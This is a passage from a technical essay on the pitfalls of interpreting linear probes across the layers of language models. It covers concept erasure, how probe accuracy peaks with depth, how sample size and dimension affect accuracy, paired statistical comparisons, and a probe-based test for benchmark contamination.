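| Edible | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Inedible | 1.6 | −0.4 |

The edible and inedible objects now both have a mean of zero, so no linear probe trained on the whole list can beat a constant prediction. A linear probe can still read edibility perfectly among the natural objects alone.

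He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If two binary variables are associated, equalising the means for one either removes the linear signal for the other or leaves the first readable among items with the same value of the second. They confirm this with image models' activations on chest X-rays. Of the images with a chest tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. After LEACE erased the chest-tube variable from the activations, a classifier could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis.

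Their alternative equalises the means separately within each value of the second variable. In the layer that stores both properties, this would remove the difference edibility makes among natural objects and among artificial ones, but keep naturalness. If the output then changed, the cause could not be the loss of naturalness, but it could still be the loss of another correlate that the researcher had not held fixed, such as being found in kitchens.

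## What accuracy across layers shows

Fitting a probe to every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Many papers treat the peak of this curve as the layer where the model represents the variable most strongly. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which probes a language model doing arithmetic, takes accuracy at or near 100% as a sign that the model has formed a clear and stable representation at that layer, and uses such scores to locate the critical layers. Bogdan's conclusions about Llama depend on a similar inference. But a probe's accuracy also depends on the number of items and on properties of the layer unrelated to the variable, and these can move the peak.

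### The running example by layer

Bogdan compared tasks that involve one, two or four objects. The table shows where probes on the residual stream were most accurate in Llama-3.2-3b.

| What the probe predicts | Example | Data | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property of an object | An apple | 300 objects | layers 2 to 7 |
| How likely an object is in a scene | In a farm, a tractor | 342 pairs | layer 11 |
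| Whether two objects are related | A church and an organ | 60 pairs | layers 8 to 12 |
| Whether an animal eats a food | A leaf and a deer | foods and animals | layer 10 |
| Whether an analogy is valid | Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken | 50 analogies | layers 10 to 15 |

Bogdan concludes that the small model partly fits the common view that deeper layers handle more abstract information. Accuracy for object properties falls after layer 7 but rises again in the last few layers. He attributes this rise to the model preparing its next word.

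Bogdan then added about 100 words of filler after each text and recorded the activation at the last word of the filler. The probes still scored well above chance, but their accuracy now peaked in deeper layers. Filler before the text had almost no effect. He therefore thinks that deep layers also compress information from much earlier in a text, perhaps without making it more abstract.

In Llama-3.3-70b, which has 80 layers, accuracy on the tasks with two or four objects peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. The peaks were clearest in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. A dip in these outputs between the peaks means that the blocks there added little readable information, though the residual stream may still have carried what earlier blocks wrote. Bogdan suggests, as speculation, that a second hierarchy may handle wider context, or that the model may use such context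 to update its first results.

He found the double peak again in Qwen-2.5-72b, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters and sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. He describes the double peak as an effect of scale, but the DeepSeek result shows that size alone is not enough to produce it.

The order in the table partly follows from how a transformer works. The embedding of "deer" is the same whatever food came before it, so no probe can read the relation between the two until at least one attention block has carried information from "leaf" to "deer". Reading a property of a single object does not require this step. This explains why accuracy for relations starts to rise later, but not why it peaks as late as layer 10.

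### Ceilings and ties

An accuracy curve has no meaningful peak if the task is too easy. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear classifiers on 25 models to predict a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural. Accuracy was between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer for most languages, so inflection is decodable throughout, but the layers could still differ in how widely they separate the classes.

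Hai and Li likewise found an AUC close to 1 at every depth of GPT-2 Small and BERT when every sentence revealed a demographic attribute. The layers differed once they mixed in neutral sentences. The last layer was then never the best, and the first or second layer was the best in five of eight combinations of model and attribute.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a median probe accuracy of 0.998 at the first training checkpoint it examined and 0.999 at the last. These accuracies are too close to the maximum to rank checkpoints or layers. The probe's margin rose from 13.8 to 16.5, then fell to 14.8. The margin can therefore reveal differences that accuracy doesn't, although it also grows with the scale of the activations.

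When several layers tie, the choice of best layer is arbitrary. On the bracket task, probes had an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers of every small model that *Refit the Probe* trained. The paper therefore reports the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tracks all layers within 0.01 of the best score. For models that predict the next token, the single best layer on multiple-choice questions was in the first third of the network only 45.8% of the time, but an early layer always scored within 0.01 of the best.

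How the researcher reads out the activations can also move the peak. In the same paper, the peak for one family of sentence models was at a median depth of 8% when the researchers averaged over tokens and 83% when they used the last token.

Bogdan's average curve for object properties rises after the embedding and falls after layer 7, so ceilings and ties cannot explain it. The readout might explain part of the initial rise. When a noun spans several tokens, Bogdan averages them, and he suggests that the first layers may be joining these tokens together. Repeating the analysis with single-token nouns would test this.

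### Scale, dimension and sample size

Activations vary along many directions in some layers and few in others. Li and Subramani counted how many principal components account for half the variance. In GPT-2-XL, the number was 113 in the first layer, 1 in the middle and 118 in the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 373 in the first layer, 240 in the middle and 35 in the last.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar compression in the middle layers of Pythia models. The researchers propose that it helps explain why middle layers outperform the last layer by up to 16% on 32 text-embedding tasks. Part of their evidence is that measures such as compression correlate with task scores across the layers of one model. This correlation is weak evidence of a causal link, since any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate.

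Compression can raise a probe's accuracy even if the layer separates the classes less clearly. Suppose that the class means are 2m standard deviations apart, the noise is equally strong in p directions, and the classes are the same size. A difference-of-means probe trained on n items then has an accuracy of about

Φ(m² / √(m² + p/n))

The term p/n is the cost of estimating the direction from a limited sample. The table compares two made-up layers.

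| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between class means | 4 | 3 |
| Directions with noise | 800 | 100 |
| Accuracy with 100 training items | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy with 250 training items | 93.2% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy with unlimited training items | 97.7% | 93.3% |

The earlier layer separates the classes better, but the later one wins when there are only 100 training items.

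Bogdan trained each probe for object properties on 250 texts and each probe for relatedness on 100. His design does not rule out that the smaller sample alone moved the relatedness peak to deeper layers, which could happen if the number of noisy directions falls with depth in Llama-3.2-3b, as the Llama-3.1-8B figures suggest. Repeating the object-property experiment with 120 of its 300 objects would show how far its peak moves. The scene task has 342 pairs and still peaks at layer 11, which is evidence that sample size is not the full explanation, though these pairs involve only 114 objects.

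A layer's scale or dimension also cannot explain the order of the peaks unless its effect differs between tasks. If the effect were the same for every task, it would favour the same layers each time.

### Normalisation, memorisation and difficulty

Llama models rescale the residual stream once more after the last layer. The widely used Transformers library returns this rescaled vector as the final entry in its list of activations, so a jump at the end of an accuracy curve may come from the rescaling. Bogdan recorded the residual stream as it entered each layer, before the final rescaling, so the rescaling cannot have caused the late rise for object properties.

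Memorisation is often easier in early layers, as the control task for ELMo showed. Li and Subramani could predict a word's dictionary form with 0.8 to 1.0 accuracy in the first layers, but in one model this fell to 0.3 by the last layer. Memorising individual words cannot raise the scores in Bogdan's first experiment. For the scene task, he kept all pairs with the same object in one fold, though a scene could still appear in both the training and test sets. He describes no grouping for the relatedness task. If a pair and its reversed version were in different folds, the probe would do best at layers where it can easily recognise both words, which may not be the layers that best represent relatedness.

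Tasks of unequal difficulty are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once, but one of Bogdan's comparisons avoids most of this problem. He trained probes on the analogy texts to distinguish valid analogies from ones with the second and fourth words swapped. Accuracy peaked around layer 10 at the second word, where only the first relation is visible, and around layer 12 at the fourth word. Both positions use the same analogies and labels, so neither sample size nor the choice of objects can explain the gap. But the gap is only two layers, and he gives no uncertainty interval for either peak.

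### Comparing two layers

Two layers should be compared on the same items and folds, with the same procedure for standardising and choosing C. The researcher can then look at the items on which the two probes disagree. Suppose that the probe on layer 5 gets 252 of 300 objects right and the probe on layer 12 gets 240. Both are right about 228 objects, only the first about 24, and only the second about 12. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of

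√(24 + 12 − 12²/300) / 300 = 2.0 points

Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 3.1 points. The 2.0-point estimate is somewhat too small because the training sets overlap. For an average over 20 properties, the researcher averages each object's 20 differences and then computes the standard error over objects.

The location of the peak needs an interval too:

1. Draw 300 objects at random with replacement, and keep all copies of an object in the same fold.
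2. Run the whole procedure at every layer and record the best layer.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the best layers.

To compare two tasks, the researcher records the difference between their peak layers in each round. If the interval for this difference excludes zero, that is evidence that the tasks peak at different depths. Each draw contains only about 63% of the distinct objects, so the peak may shift slightly, for the reason shown in the table of two layers.

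The range of layers that score close to the peak can be very wide. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) probed Qwen3-1.7B for whether an answer about an obscure subject was correct, among other variables. For this variable, the layers within one standard deviation of the peak covered nearly the whole network, and the paper draws no conclusion about depth from the result. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found a peak AUC of 0.726 at layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, with an interval of 0.708 to 0.745 that overlaps those of most neighbouring layers. Layers with overlapping intervals may still differ, because the paired difference between two layers can be much more precise than either layer's score.

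In the second half of Llama-3.3-70b, the accuracy of probes on attention outputs zigzags from one layer to the next. Bogdan found a correlation of −0.33 between adjacent changes in accuracy and close to zero between changes further apart. He suspects that neighbouring layers coordinate what they represent, but random errors in the measured accuracies could also produce this pattern.

Independent errors would produce much the same pattern. If one layer scores too high by luck, accuracy rises at that layer and falls at the next. With pure noise, adjacent changes have a correlation of −0.5, and changes further apart have a correlation of zero. In the large model, the changes had an average correlation of 0.31 across experiments, compared with 0.06 in the small one. This agreement is better evidence for a real effect, though differences in the scale or dimension of the attention outputs could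 still explain it.

Some researchers report the onset, the layer where accuracy first rises, instead of the peak. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) prefers the onset because the highest of many noisy scores is inflated and because the paper studies when information first becomes available. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) defines the onset as the first layer where accuracy is at least 0.6, and also reports the share of layers above that threshold. The onset depends on the threshold, and noise can push accuracy above it too early. Requiring several consecutive layers above the threshold reduces this error.

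When accuracy rises across layers and then levels off, it is useful to report the onset, meaning the layers where accuracy first exceeds a baseline. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), balanced accuracy on a 70B model rose from 0.63 at layer 0 and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. A probe on a much smaller model, which had not written the responses, reached 0.72 using only the prompts. The layers where the 70B model's accuracy rises above 0.72 are more informative than its peak of 0.866, because the peak hardly differs from the rest of the plateau.

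### A curve that rises without the variable

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tests whether probes can detect benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. The probe learns to separate suspect items from reference items that the model has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the model may represent familiar items differently.

The texts themselves may also differ between the two sets. The WikiMIA data set takes its suspect items from Wikipedia texts that predate a model's training cutoff and its reference items from later ones, so their topics and vocabulary differ. Braun trained a classifier on features such as averaged token embeddings, short letter strings, text length and likelihoods from another model. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.856, although none of these features depends on how the tested model processes the text.

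Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's accuracy does not solve the problem. In simulations without contamination, the largest difference across layers was significant in 3% of cases when the text classifier had 96 features and in 99% when it had 1,200, because a classifier with more features was less accurate. Braun therefore tests the shape of the accuracy curve across layers. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that sum to zero, so adding a constant to every layer's accuracy does not change it. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, for example, accuracies of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.66 give 0.06, and so do 0.70, 0.74 and 0.76.

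This statistic is valid only if the difference between the texts is equally easy to read at every layer. When Braun simulated a surface difference that became 50% easier to read with depth, the test wrongly detected contamination in 72% of cases. To correct for this, he splits the reference items into two groups that differ in surface features. He chooses the split so that a probe on the embeddings separates the two groups about as well as it separates the suspect items from the reference items. Neither group contains items the model has seen, so their curve serves as a baseline.

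In real models, the baseline for WikiMIA varied by 29.1 percentage points across the layers of Pythia-160M and by 12.6 points across those of Pythia-410M, with a peak in the middle of the network. A researcher who expected a flat baseline could easily have mistaken this peak for the place where the model represents familiarity. For sets that the text classifier could not separate, the baseline varied by only 2.7 to 3.9 points. Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 between the text classifier's accuracy and the variation in the baseline, but the six tests form two clusters, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between WikiMIA and the other sets.

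Braun then tested models that had deliberately been trained on a random half of the questions in PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. The text classifier was at chance here, with 0.508 to 0.515 accuracy. One of four tests was significant (p = 0.0075), for a model trained on each question seven times. The model trained on each question 50 times gave no significant result.

The permutation test had treated the baseline as exact. When Braun repeated its random split eight times, the standard deviation of the correction was 1.31 times that of the permuted scores. A one-sided p of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations. Including the baseline's variance multiplies the standard deviation by

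√(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65

and 2.43/1.65 is 1.47, which corresponds to a p of about 0.07. Braun added random noise of this size to the permuted scores and got 0.0745. This value is itself approximate, because it assumes that the baseline's errors are Gaussian and independent of the permuted scores. The result is no longer significant, but it does not show that the models lack a signal for familiarity, since the test can miss small effects.

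### Transformers trained on artificial grammars

An accuracy curve is easier to interpret when the researcher knows every variable behind the text. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar works like the one in Cagnetta and Acevedo's experiment, but each symbol is replaced by two or three others, and there are only three rounds of replacement. Each model receives all the resulting tokens except the last, which it has to predict.

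The symbols from the intermediate rounds are hidden variables with known values, and Parley could also calculate the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. Each probe had 32,768 training activations, each with at most 512 entries, so small sample size is much less of a problem here than in Bogdan's comparison.

When every symbol had exactly three successors, the sentence structure was always the same. A three-layer transformer then followed the grammar step by step, in the simple hierarchy that researchers often hope to find in language models. Parley trained probes to predict the missing token, and after each layer the probes reached the lowest loss possible using one more level of the grammar's rules.

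When the number of successors varied, the model also had to work out how the tokens were grouped. In transformers with 6 and 12 layers, accuracy for the most abstract hidden symbol rose until the middle layer and then stayed about the same, while predictions of the missing token kept improving through the second half of the layers. This fits an algorithm that first builds the hidden structure from the tokens and then works back down to the missing token.

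The most accurate layer for the hidden symbol would be an arbitrary point on the plateau, so the layer where accuracy stops rising is a better guide to when the symbol becomes fully readable. Parley also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The probes could read each hidden symbol only once the loss had fallen to a level that required it. This is better evidence that the model uses the symbols than a curve over layers alone, though Parley did not test this use by changing the activations.

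The most abstract symbol was fully readable by about layer 3 of the 6-layer model and layer 6 of the 12-layer model, although both had learned the same grammar. A layer's number therefore does not measure how much computation a variable requires, and a peak at layer 10 of 28 is not directly comparable to one at layer 14 of 80.
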